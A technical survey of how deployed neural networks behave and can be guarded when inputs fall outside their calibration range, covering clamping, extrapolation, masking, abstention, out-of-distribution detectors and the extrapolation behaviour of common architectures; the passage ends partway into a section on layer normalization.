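# How deployed neural networks should handle inputs outside their calibration range: clamping, extrapolation, masking and abstention

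## Calibration ranges, how inputs leave them, and the possible responses

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of example data, and engineers often compress the result so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Both steps depend on data that covers a limited range. For example, a weather station's record contains a hottest day, and a network trained on that record has no evidence about anything hotter. The *calibration range* of an input, or of a number inside the network, is the set of values covered by the data used for training or compression. When a deployed network encounters a value outside this range, the software must still handle it by some rule. The size of the resulting error depends heavily on that rule, which engineers may have chosen or may have inherited from a library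 without noticing.

### Three calibration ranges

The simplest case is a sensor reading. If a network takes air temperature as an input and its training data ran from −10 °C to 40 °C, that is the calibration range for that input.

Compression also creates ranges inside the network. Quantization stores and computes a network's numbers in a format with few bits, which has a smallest and a largest value. Google's *Post-training quantization*, the documentation for a tool that prepares models for phones and microcontrollers, describes an 8-bit scheme in which each activation (a number that an inner layer computes and passes to the next) becomes an integer between −128 and 127. An offset and a scale turn the integer back into a real number. With an offset of zero and a scale of 0.05, the format runs from −6.4 to 6.35. To pick the scale, the tool finds the minimum and maximum of every activation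 by running the network on a sample of roughly 100 to 500 inputs. If one input in a thousand produces an unusually large activation, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing no such input, so some activations will fall outside the range even if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

Engineers also deliberately set these limits tighter than the range of the data, because a narrower range leaves finer steps for the common values. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes a percentile method that clips the largest 1% of magnitudes in the calibration data when set to 99%.

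The remaining case is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at grid points spanning a limited range. *Singularity Formation* (2026) gives an example in which six grid points run from −1 to 1. If values between −3 and 3 arrive during training, the procedure stretches the grid to −3, −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. The same six points then cover three times the width, so the curve can capture less detail. After training, the grid normally stays fixed.

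### The Kolmogorov-Arnold layer

One type of network consists almost entirely of such splines, which makes the problem at the edge of the range unusually easy to see. In an ordinary network, a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to each sum. Arithmetic of that kind accepts any number. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, which *KAN* (2024) introduced, instead puts a learned function of one variable on every connection and adds the results:

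$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i), \qquad \phi(x) = w_b\,b(x) + w_s\,\mathrm{spline}(x)$$

Here $x_i$ are the layer's inputs, $y_j$ its outputs, and $w_b$ and $w_s$ are learned weights. The base function $b$ is usually the SiLU, $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is defined for every input and stays close to zero for very negative numbers and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The spline is a weighted sum of B-splines, bumps that each cover only a few neighbouring grid intervals, and training fits the height of each bump. There is no fitted curve past the end of the grid.

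The SiLU term of φ continues past the edge of the grid but the spline term does not, so someone has to decide what the spline contributes there, even if that is nothing. In *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues (2025) observe that the SiLU dominates outside the grid, and that a KAN whose inputs mostly fall there is no different from an ordinary network with SiLU activations.

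Values can leave their calibration range at many points in a network. *LUT-KAN* (Kuznetsov, 2026) builds a KAN that detects denial-of-service attacks from 78 features of network traffic, with inner layers of 32 and 16 units and a single output. The network has 3,024 learned functions, and every prediction involves 126 numbers that must each fall within a grid's range.

### Neighbouring ideas

"Calibration" also has a meaning in machine learning that is unrelated to ranges. A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases it rates 80% likely turn out as predicted.

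Distribution shift means any difference between the data a network meets in use and the data used to train or calibrate it. It can happen even when every value is in range. For example, the calibration data may include temperatures of 35 °C and a metre of snow on the ground, but not both at once, and checking each feature separately won't catch the unfamiliar combination. Shift can also make values less extreme. *Calibration Bets on the Past* (Ye, 2026) tested networks that forecast the volatility of S&P 500 stocks, setting activation ranges each year from the previous year's data. Markets were much calmer in 2021 than in 2020, so ranges that covered 2020's extremes were too wide. At 4 bits, where the format has only 15 levels, the resulting coarse steps made the forecasts considerably less accurate.

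### How values leave the range

Ye's data also contain the most obvious cause, which is that the world changes. In 2020 the COVID-19 shock repeatedly pushed the daily spread of returns across stocks past the largest spread of 2019, the year that had supplied the ranges. (The spread is a stand-in here. It describes the market, and Ye did not use it to count how many activations went over their limits.)

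Faulty sensors and unit errors also produce out-of-range values, but not always. If a supplier starts sending Fahrenheit to the temperature network above, a true 20 °C arrives as 68, far over the limit of 40, while a true 0 °C arrives as 32, which is wrong but still within the range.

Inside the network, one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and they can fall outside the range that the next layer covers. Bodner and colleagues found that layer outputs in their convolutional KANs did not stay within the next grid's default range of −1 to 1. One of their remedies was batch normalization, which shifts and scales a layer's outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They note that this brings most values into range but not all. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about a third of them still fall outside −1 to 1. *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*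 (Moody and Usevitch, 2025) addresses the same mismatch during training, when output ranges keep changing as earlier layers learn. Its method tracks the values that fall off each grid and stretches the grid when there are too many. In deployment, an odd combination of inputs can still push the next layer's inputs out of range, because each $y_j$ is a sum. If many terms are large at once, the total can exceed anything in the calibration data even when each term is within its usual range.

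Inputs can also count as out of range because of how the software treats the ends of the spline's grid. Pipelines often clip inputs to fixed limits, say −3 and 3, so every value above 3 becomes exactly 3. Numerical code commonly counts the left end of a grid as inside and the right end as outside. If the grid also ends at 3, this convention puts all those clipped values out of range. In Kuznetsov's tests, this happened to about 10% of samples. Counting both ends as inside reduced the figure to zero with the same data and model.

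Feedback is the most worrying cause of out-of-range inputs, because a bad response to one can produce the next. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford and Clark, 2022) describes climate simulations in which a learned component corrects a physics model at each step. Each correction changes the simulated climate, which becomes the next input, and the combined model regularly drifts into states unlike its training data and often crashes. *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022) raises the same concern about predictions that push a simulation farther and farther out of range. Feedback also makes the range hard to establish beforehand. In *Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which models how materials deform, the inputs to the KANs depend on the model's own intermediate predictions,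 so the dataset alone does not give their range. These KANs extrapolate linearly beyond the grid, with a risk of numerical instability when inputs go well past it.

### True extremes and corrupted readings

An out-of-range value may be correct but rare, or it may be an error. The right response depends on which it is, and the value alone is often not enough to tell.

The satellite record of the Antarctic ozone hole shows how hard it can be to tell whether an out-of-range reading is an error. NASA's software was not a neural network, but it had the equivalent of a calibration range. Its algorithm relied on 21 standard profiles of ozone against altitude, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and it flagged readings far outside those limits as unreliable. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) recounts that when the team processed the readings for September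 and October 1983, in June 1984, the software rejected a large amount of Antarctic data. The team reasonably suspected the instrument, because the satellite was well past its one-year design life. They soon ruled that out and looked for an independent measurement. The ground station at the South Pole had normal-looking values about twice as high as the satellite's, but these were wrong, presumably because of an operator's error. Further data from the station confirmed the satellite's readings only in October 1984.

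Bhartia and McPeters are NASA scientists writing partly to rebut the textbook story that NASA noticed the low values only after British researchers published theirs in May 1985. Whoever is right about the delay, the out-of-range readings were true and the in-range readings were corrupted. A range check can start an investigation, but finishing this one took a second instrument, and the first attempt to use one misled everyone for months.

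If the software had replaced every reading below 200 units with 200, its maps would have shown a flat floor where the hole was deepest. The team instead built new profiles by extrapolating the trend between the 200-unit and 250-unit profiles. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the errors in the published maps turned out not to be large. Extrapolation was a good choice because the extreme values were real. With a stuck sensor or a Fahrenheit reading, it would usually be a terrible choice, because the output error grows as the false value gets further from the range, and it is more sensible to discard the value.

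### The responses

Suppose the earlier temperature network, with a range that ends at 40, receives a reading of 46. Let $f$ be its fitted output as a function of temperature.

| Response | What it returns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp (saturate) | The output at the nearest limit, $f(40)$ | The limits |
| Extrapolate | A continuation of the fitted function, for instance the straight line $f(40) + 6f'(40)$, or the result of a prescribed rule | The limits, and a reason to believe that the continuation holds |
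| Mask | The output of the rest of the system, with the learned component's contribution at zero; in a KAN, the base function without the spline | A detector (a rule that decides whether an input is inside or outside), and a remainder that works alone |
| Rescale | The output for a transformed value that lies inside the range and keeps its place in the order, so 46 still ranks above 45 | An order-preserving transformation, ideally one already in place during training |
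| Abstain | No prediction | A detector, and a fallback: a simpler model, a safe action or a person to take the case |

If the calibration range ends at 40, clamping turns both 41 and 400 into 40, which can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the number meant. Rescaling preserves the difference, but a transformation that brings 46 below 40 generally has to change ordinary readings too, and a network that never trained on the rescaled values will process them incorrectly. For this reason, *KAN* presents normalization as part of the network's design and an alternative to updating the grids, rather than as a fix applied afterward.

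Engineers can also use a dynamic range, which software recomputes from the data at run time, instead of a static range, which they fix before deployment. One mode of Google's tool does this for activations. A dynamic range can keep a large activation from exceeding the largest value the format can represent, but the network learns nothing more about such values, so its prediction may be just as poor.

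Masking and abstention require an explicit decision that an input is outside the calibration range. Clamping and extrapolation are natural defaults because they can happen within the arithmetic, without such a decision or any record.

### Defaults that nobody chose

Kuznetsov points out that spline libraries often handle out-of-range inputs implicitly: some extrapolate, some clamp, and some return "not a number". A documented example is scikit-learn's *SplineTransformer*, a tool in a widely used Python library that turns each input feature into a set of B-spline values for a model to work with. By default it spaces its grid from the minimum to the maximum of the training feature. A parameter called "extrapolation" then governs everything beyond, and it has five settings:

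- "error" stops with an error message, which is abstention without a fallback.
- "constant" clamps.
- "linear" continues in a straight line.
- "continue" extends the polynomial piece at the boundary, a cubic unless the user picks another degree, so the result can grow very quickly.
- "periodic" wraps around, which suits a feature such as the day of the year.

The default is "constant", so inputs are clamped unless the user chooses another option. With clamping, readings of 46 and 460 produce exactly the same features as a reading of 40.

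None of the five settings masks out-of-range inputs. The closest alternative is a separate option for missing values, which sets all the spline values to zero. B-spline values sum to one for any real reading within the range, so the model can distinguish an all-zero row from such a reading. But the option applies only to missing values, so an engineer who wanted to mask extreme values would have to mark them as missing first.

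Exporting the model narrows the choice further. yobx's *spline_transformer* converts the scikit-learn tool to ONNX, a common format for moving models between systems. It implements the default as an explicit clip on the input and also supports "continue", and both settings return a number for any reading. It does not support "error", "linear" or "periodic", so a team that had set its model to reject out-of-range readings cannot keep that protection when exporting this way.

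## Recording the range and detecting inputs outside it

Masking and abstention rely on a detector that engineers usually have to build without any examples of the inputs it should catch. The options range from storing two numbers per feature to searching the whole training set. The methods that need more storage and computation are mainly useful for detecting unfamiliar combinations of familiar values.

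The software has to record the range and check inputs against it before any clipping. If it clips inputs to −3 and 3 first, the recorded range can't be wider than that, and no later input will exceed those limits.

### The min-max box

The most compact record is the smallest and largest training value of each feature. The detector flags an input if any feature is outside its limits, which together form a box. For the 158 temperatures and humidities that describe one column of air in Sanford and Clark's climate model, the record is 316 numbers.

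The box flags too many normal inputs when there are many features and few training points. Suppose the training set has $n$ independent points, and a new, perfectly ordinary point comes from the same distribution. For one continuous feature, the new value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It is outside the limits only if it comes first or last, which has probability $2/(n+1)$. With $d$ independent features, the chance of being inside the whole box is

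$$P(\text{inside}) = \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d \approx e^{-2d/n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 158$ this is about 0.73, so the box flags 27% of normal inputs. Lowering that to 1% would take about 31,000 training points. Sanford and Clark had 2.83 million, for which the formula gives roughly 0.01%. Real features are rarely independent, and correlated ones tend to go out of range on the same inputs, which reduces the share of inputs flagged. If all 158 features were perfectly correlated, 1,000 points would give a rate of 0.2%.

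Percentile limits depend less on single extreme values, but they cause more false alarms. Limits at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles flag 1% of normal values on each feature, so with 158 independent features, about 80% of normal inputs have at least one flagged value. Flagging only 1% of normal inputs overall would require limits that flag about 0.006% of values on each feature, and 1,000 points are too few to estimate such extreme percentiles. Combining the features into one score and setting a percentile limit on that score works better.

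The box also accepts combinations that never occurred in training. For example, suppose the readings of two thermometers on the same mast have a correlation of 0.9. With 1,000 training records that follow a bell curve, each thermometer's limits will be a little over 3 standard deviations from its mean. If one thermometer now reads 2 standard deviations above its mean and the other 2 below, one of them has almost certainly failed, but the box accepts both readings because each is within its limits. Sanford and Clark point out this weakness, and in their simulations the box did far worse than a detector that follows the shape of the data.

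One remedy is to use many small boxes. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor of this kind for the inner layers of image classifiers. For each class, it clusters the activations of correctly classified training images and draws a box around each cluster. The monitor then accepts a prediction only if the activations fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class. For the thermometers, a row of small boxes along the diagonal would leave out most of the empty corners.

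They also tried "octagons", which add limits for each pair of features. An octagon would catch the thermometers at once, but its storage grows with the square of the number of features. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers caught more unfamiliar digits than octagons on one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

### Detectors that follow the shape of the data

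The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input $x$ is from the mean $\mu$ of the training data, taking into account how the features vary together:

$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T} C^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The distance is 2.1 if both thermometers read 2 standard deviations above their means, but 8.9 if one reads 2 above and the other 2 below. For two features that follow a bell curve, 99% of normal readings have a distance below about 3.0, so the contradictory pair is far outside the normal range.

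Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, applied this to environmental records, with the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data. Hsieh exempted a point if its nearest training neighbour was even farther from the centre of the data. If the test years had resembled the training years, about 1% of test points would have exceeded the cut-off. On the Englishman River in British Columbia, with 1985–1989 for training and 1990–2011 for testing, the count was 87 of 7,733, or 1.1%. On the Stave River, with the same periods, it was 991 of 7,834, or nearly 13%, so the five training years evidently did not cover the range of that river's inputs well.

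The method assumes that the data form a single elliptical cloud. If the training set consists of a winter cluster and a summer cluster, the mean may lie in the gap between them. An input at that mean gets a distance of zero even though nothing like it occurred in training.

A one-class support vector machine, the detector that worked best for Sanford and Clark, can follow more complicated shapes. It scores an input by its similarity to selected training points $x_i$, called support vectors:

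$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2\right)$$

Training chooses the weights $\alpha_i$, and an input counts as inside if its score reaches a cut-off. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the version that used only the 79 temperatures, $\gamma$ was 4/79. An input that differs from a support vector by 0.1 on every normalized temperature then has a similarity of 0.96, and one that differs by 1 on every temperature has a similarity of 0.02. Increasing $\gamma$ makes the region tighter and more irregular, while decreasing it makes the region smoother but may include too much. Sanford and Clark allowed at most one support vector per 10,000 training samples, so each check involves fewer than 300 comparisons.

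Nearest-neighbour methods skip the fitting and keep the reference data itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest training example, with no assumption about the shape of the data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Pass $n$ reference inputs through the network and take each one's vector of activations at an inner layer.
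2. Scale every vector to length 1.
3. Compute each vector's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and sort the distances.
4. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, use the distance at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 1,000 reference inputs and a rate of 1%, that is the 990th smallest.

Because of step 2, a fault that makes every activation in the layer ten times larger leaves the scaled vector and the distance unchanged. Range checks with this version therefore need separate limits on the size of the activations.

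Storing all of Sanford and Clark's training samples would also take about 450 million numbers, compared with 316 for the box. Search speed is less of an obstacle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* reports that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

### Histograms inside a spline network

AdaptKAN, Moody and Usevitch's variant of the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, stores the record of the range in the network itself. It keeps a histogram for every input to every layer, with one bin per grid interval, one for values below the grid and one for values above it. After each training batch, it multiplies the old counts by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ times the new ones, so older batches gradually count for less.

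The grid stretches when either outside bin gets too full, for example when it holds more values than the fullest bin inside the grid. It then extends to the smallest and largest values seen so far in training, so a single extreme value can determine how far it stretches.

The grid shrinks when both the outside bin and the last inside bin at one end fall below $\alpha(1-\alpha)^p$, which is what one stray value still contributes to its bin after $p$ more batches. If $p$ is the number of batches in one pass through the data, a value that never recurs stops preventing the grid from shrinking after about one pass. The number of intervals stays the same, and the software refits the splines after each change.

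The same histograms can serve as a detector once training ends. If $P_j(x_j)$ is the share of training values in the bin where feature $j$ falls, the score for an input with $N$ features is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_j(x_j)$$

and a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. An empty bin would give the logarithm of zero, so in practice the software needs some minimum share, and that choice determines how much one out-of-range feature counts among hundreds of normal ones. The score also treats each feature separately. The two thermometers would score about the same whether they agreed or contradicted each other.

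Moody and Usevitch tested the score on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. They built histograms from the features of ordinary image classifiers rather than using AdaptKAN itself. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. "Near" test images are similar photographs of other things, and "far" ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The measure is AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a better score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50.

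| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms | 88.9 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 86.6 |
| Histograms plus classifier confidence | 89.1 | 95.2 | 75.3 | 88.2 |
| Classifier confidence alone | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |

Histograms plus confidence averaged 83.9 over all the CIFAR-100 test sets, the best of the methods compared. On CIFAR-10 the combination scored 93.2, slightly behind two other methods. The histograms are strong on far images and weak on near ones. This is expected because the score ignores combinations of values, and near images probably produce ordinary values in unusual combinations. The far results are more relevant to detecting values that have left their range. Nearest neighbours would be better for detecting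 subtler shifts.

### A guardrail in a software library

NVIDIA's *Guardrails* documentation for its PhysicsNeMo library of physics models describes a detector that combines two of these methods inside a network. The detector currently works with one model, GeoTransolver, and NVIDIA labels it experimental.

The guard records the minimum and maximum of each number in the model's internal representation of global parameters, such as inlet air speed or material thickness. It also stores internal descriptions of the training shapes and measures a new shape's average distance to its 10 nearest neighbours among them. To set the threshold, it computes the same distance for each stored shape, excluding the shape itself, and multiplies the 99th percentile by 1.5. NVIDIA suggests raising the multiplier toward 2 or 3 if ordinary validation data triggers warnings, and lowering it toward 1 if known out-of-range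 inputs go undetected.

Recording during training is convenient, but it may make the limits wider than they should be. The store of shapes drops its oldest entries when it is full, whereas the running minimum and maximum cover all of training. They may therefore include values from early in training, when the model's internal representation was still changing.

When an input fails either check, the software prints a warning and the model still returns its prediction. This is sensible for an engineer exploring car designs at a screen. In an automated pipeline where nobody reads the warning, the network's default behavior determines how the input is handled.

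NVIDIA also offers a check that runs before the model. It reduces each 3D shape to 22 measurements, such as position, size and surface area, and ranks them against the training shapes. In NVIDIA's example, it warns at the 99th percentile and rejects at the 99.9th. With only 500 training shapes, the 99.9th-percentile limit would reject a shape only if it were more extreme than all 500.

### Setting the threshold without out-of-range examples

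AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, but a deployed detector needs a single cut-off. Moody and Usevitch suggest choosing it using both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Most teams don't have representative unfamiliar examples, and a cut-off tuned on unrepresentative ones may not work on later inputs.

The alternative is to choose a false-alarm rate and set the cut-off from normal data alone. Researchers commonly set it to keep 95% of normal inputs, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) note in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. In deployment, that cut-off would send one normal input in 20 to the fallback. Sanford and Clark instead used the lowest score of any training sample as the cut-off, so every training sample counts as inside. With 2.83 million samples this rule is lenient, and a single odd sample can determine the cut-off.

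Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns a chosen rate into a guarantee. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, describe the version for detectors. Set aside $n$ normal inputs that played no part in training the detector, and give each a score $s$ that is higher for stranger inputs. For a new input $x$, compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

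and flag it if $p$ is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 reference inputs and $\alpha$ = 1%, the rule flags an input when no more than 9 of them score as high. The chance of flagging a normal input is then at most 1%, whatever the detector and whatever the shape of the data. The rule needs at least 99 reference inputs to flag anything at that level, because with fewer of them $p$ can't get as low as 0.01.

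The guarantee holds only while normal inputs keep coming from the same distribution as the reference set. It also doesn't limit how many out-of-range inputs the detector misses, so even a detector that gave random scores would satisfy it. The number missed depends on what the out-of-range inputs look like.

### Bad data in the record

All of these methods treat the reference data as normal. If a temperature record contains one false reading of 400 °C, a min-max detector will accept any reading up to 400 °C. An attacker who can add training data can widen the range the same way.

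A single bad value barely affects a percentile threshold, but a small percentage of bad values can shift it. If the highest-scoring 5% of the reference data is bad, the 99th percentile lies among the bad points. Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image datasets, with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The actual rate fell to 0.4%, but the same detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean reference set.

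Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of points removed unusual but valid points along with the outliers, and false alarms rose to 3.6%. Having a person check only the 50 highest-scoring points and delete the real outliers worked better. This recovered most of the lost detections: the detector caught 1.8 times as many outliers as it did with the contaminated set, with false alarms at 0.8%. Most teams would probably gain more from spending an hour checking the 50 highest-scoring records than from using a more sophisticated detector.

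AdaptKAN's fading histograms handle brief corruption automatically. Moody and Usevitch trained networks on a control problem, replacing the data with random noise in 10 of 1,000 passes. With three layers, the best AdaptKAN run had a final error of 0.021, compared with 0.040 to 0.047 when the grid was periodically reset from a single batch. The experiment measured the network's accuracy but did not test detection, and longer-lasting corruption would not fade.

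### Checking inputs only, or inner layers too

An input that looks ordinary can still push an inner layer out of range, so checking only the network's inputs will miss some cases. Checking every layer takes little computation when each has a fixed numerical range, as in a spline network or a statically quantized one. Kuznetsov's traffic classifier would need 252 comparisons per prediction, two for each of its 126 grid inputs. The check requires no statistical judgement, because it only tests whether each value is within the fixed range, and it also shows which layer first went out of range.

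Deciding which layers to monitor for unfamiliar patterns is harder. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, argue that middle layers are as informative as the next-to-last layer, which most methods use, and report gains from combining them. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that any single middle layer gave at best small and inconsistent improvements over the final one. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because *Mysteries of the Deep* tested layers one at a time in that comparison and scored them by class probabilities, while other methods measure distances between activations.

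Results from Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the best layers for detecting unfamiliar inputs depend on the kind of input. They fitted weights for combining layers, using one set of unfamiliar images at a time. The best weights favoured early layers on one medical dataset, middle layers on another and late layers on everyday photographs. Even for the same classifier, two different sets of unfamiliar photographs led to different weights. Layers chosen using one kind of anomaly may therefore be the wrong ones for another. Krumpl and colleagues instead join the activations of several layers into one vector and fit a single detector to it, using only normal data.

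Running a separate detector on each layer is simpler, but *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) points out that each detector needs its own threshold. The false alarms also add up: four layers that each flag 1% of normal inputs can together flag up to 4%. In Henzinger and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, most of the extra warnings from monitoring more layers were correct. The extra layers helped most when the network was trained on only a few digits. When it was trained on many, the last hidden layer alone was nearly enough. Enlarging every box by 9% removed the false alarms in a test with five known digits, and choosing that margin requires only normal images.

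For models that predict quantities, the output can also help with detection. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2026) estimates the joint likelihood of the input and the model's prediction, so an ordinary input with an implausible prediction can also get a low reliability score.

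## What networks do outside their range when no rule is set

A network with no rule for out-of-range inputs still returns an output, because its formula accepts any number. Far from the data, that output depends mostly on the architecture, especially the activation function (the fixed function each unit applies to its weighted sum) and any normalization between layers. Setting no rule is therefore also a policy, and for simple networks an engineer can work out its effect on paper.

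### One input

The ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, is the simplest common activation function. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i)$$

Each unit switches on or off at its breakpoint, $x = -b_i/w_i$, and $f$ is a straight line between neighbouring breakpoints. To the right of the last breakpoint, only the units with a positive $w_i$ are on, so the slope stays fixed at the sum of $a_i w_i$ over those units. Deeper ReLU networks also consist of finitely many straight pieces, so they have a last breakpoint too.

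Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the example of a network that learns $x^2$ from data between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at $x = 3$, so a good fit continues as roughly the line $6x - 9$ beyond that point. The error is then $(x-3)^2$, which is 9 at $x = 6$ and 729 at $x = 30$.

Many language models use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly linear on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network usually doesn't level off on either side. Their 64-unit network had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and each group produced a straight line on its own side. At $x = 200$ the output was about 1,100, whereas $x^2$ is 40,000. When they varied the width and the random seed, 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides.

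Networks of tanh or sigmoid units level off outside their range. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a one-input network of this kind converges exponentially to a constant on each side. The value of $\tanh z$ differs from 1 or −1 by at most $2e^{-2|z|}$, so the first layer's outputs settle quickly as the input $x$ moves further out in either direction. Every later layer then receives constants plus an exponentially shrinking remainder. The speed depends on the weights. For example, a tanh unit with a weight of 0.1 per degree needs about 26 degrees past its midpoint to get within 0.01 of its limit.

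The constant is generally not the output at the edge of the range, so this differs from clamping. When Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ with sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the correct value at both edges is 9. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't limit how much the output changes before it settles.

A radial basis function network, like the support vector score used for detection, adds up bumps centred on training points, $\sum_i \alpha_i e^{-\gamma (x - x_i)^2}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a bump falls to 2% of its height at a distance of 2 and to 0.01% at a distance of 3, so far from all the training points the output goes to zero, or to the constant term if there is one. Zero is a cautious output when the network predicts a small correction to another model, but an absurd one when it predicts air pressure.

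### A KAN past the end of its grid

*InKAN* (2026) notes that in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, the spline on each connection is zero outside the region its bumps cover, leaving only the base function. The bumps may cover more or less than the grid, depending on how the software builds them.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares splines with and without extra grid points outside the range. The extra points let whole bumps cover the edges. With $G$ intervals and polynomial degree $k$, they give $G + k$ bumps instead of $G - k$. For the earlier grid of six points from −1 to 1, cubic pieces give 8 bumps instead of 2, and the outermost ones reach three intervals past the edge. If every bump has height coefficient 1, the spline equals 1 throughout the range, 0.83 at $x = 1.4$, 0.17 at 1.8 and zero from 2.2 onward. No data supports this gradual fade, which comes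 from the tails of bumps fitted inside the range. Without the extra points, the bumps reach zero at the edge, and the curve flattens while the input is still in range.

Once the spline term is zero, the connection contributes only $w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs, so an extremely low reading in the first layer has almost no effect, while an equally extreme high reading has an effect proportional to its size.

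The slope $w_b$ is also unlikely to be right. Training fits the sum of the base function and the spline, so one can cancel the other. Suppose the grid ends at 3, the correct contribution there is 0, and $w_b$ is 1. The base function contributes 2.86 at that point, so the spline has to contribute −2.86. At $x = 10$ the spline is gone, and the connection contributes about 10. Bodner and colleagues observed that an untreated KAN outside its grid is an ordinary SiLU network. However, its weights were trained to work with the splines that are now missing.

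The code's output may also differ from the formula's. *InKAN* computes each bump as a sum of powers that should cancel exactly outside the bump, but rounding errors grow with distance and the cancellation fails. With a grid size of 100, the sum of the bumps, which should be 1, was off by more than 0.88. Limiting the coordinate that enters each bump's formula brought the error below 0.00001. Kuznetsov's LUT-KAN files store both the boundary convention and the out-of-range policy to keep the same stored KAN from giving different outputs in different software.

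### Many inputs: straight lines along rays

With several inputs, a network can leave its range in many directions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, analysed what happens along a ray, meaning the points $tv$ for a fixed direction $v$ and a growing distance $t$. They proved that for a two-layer ReLU network

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

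for any step $h > 0$. The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data, and the difference from it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide and training takes infinitesimally small steps. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth.

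Every ReLU network eventually becomes linear, and in practice this happens soon after inputs leave the training region. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of finite networks outside that region, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, across different depths, widths and training settings.

They also proved that the straight line is correct when the true function is linear and the training data covers every direction from the origin. Given enough data, the network then learns the true function everywhere. In experiments, ReLU networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, and on linear targets when the training data held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign.

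Many physical inputs, such as rainfall and wind speed, are never negative, so the origin lies at or beyond the edge of their data. Subtracting each input's mean moves the origin inside the data and largely removes that problem. This doesn't help with an input that never varied in training, because the training data can't determine its slope.

Networks with other activation functions also extrapolate well only when the target function has a matching shape. In Xu and colleagues' tests, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but they failed on other functions. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated a quadratic target, but four-layer networks did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. Wu and colleagues show that networks whose layers multiply their outputs together continue as polynomials rather than straight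 lines. This improves extrapolation if the true function is a polynomial of the right degree, but otherwise the error can grow faster than with a straight line.

### How one normalization layer bounds the output

Layer normalization replaces the numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ in a layer with

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those $n$ numbers for the current input. If an input becomes a thousand times larger, the $z_j$ and $\sigma$ both grow about a thousandfold and the ratio hardly changes.

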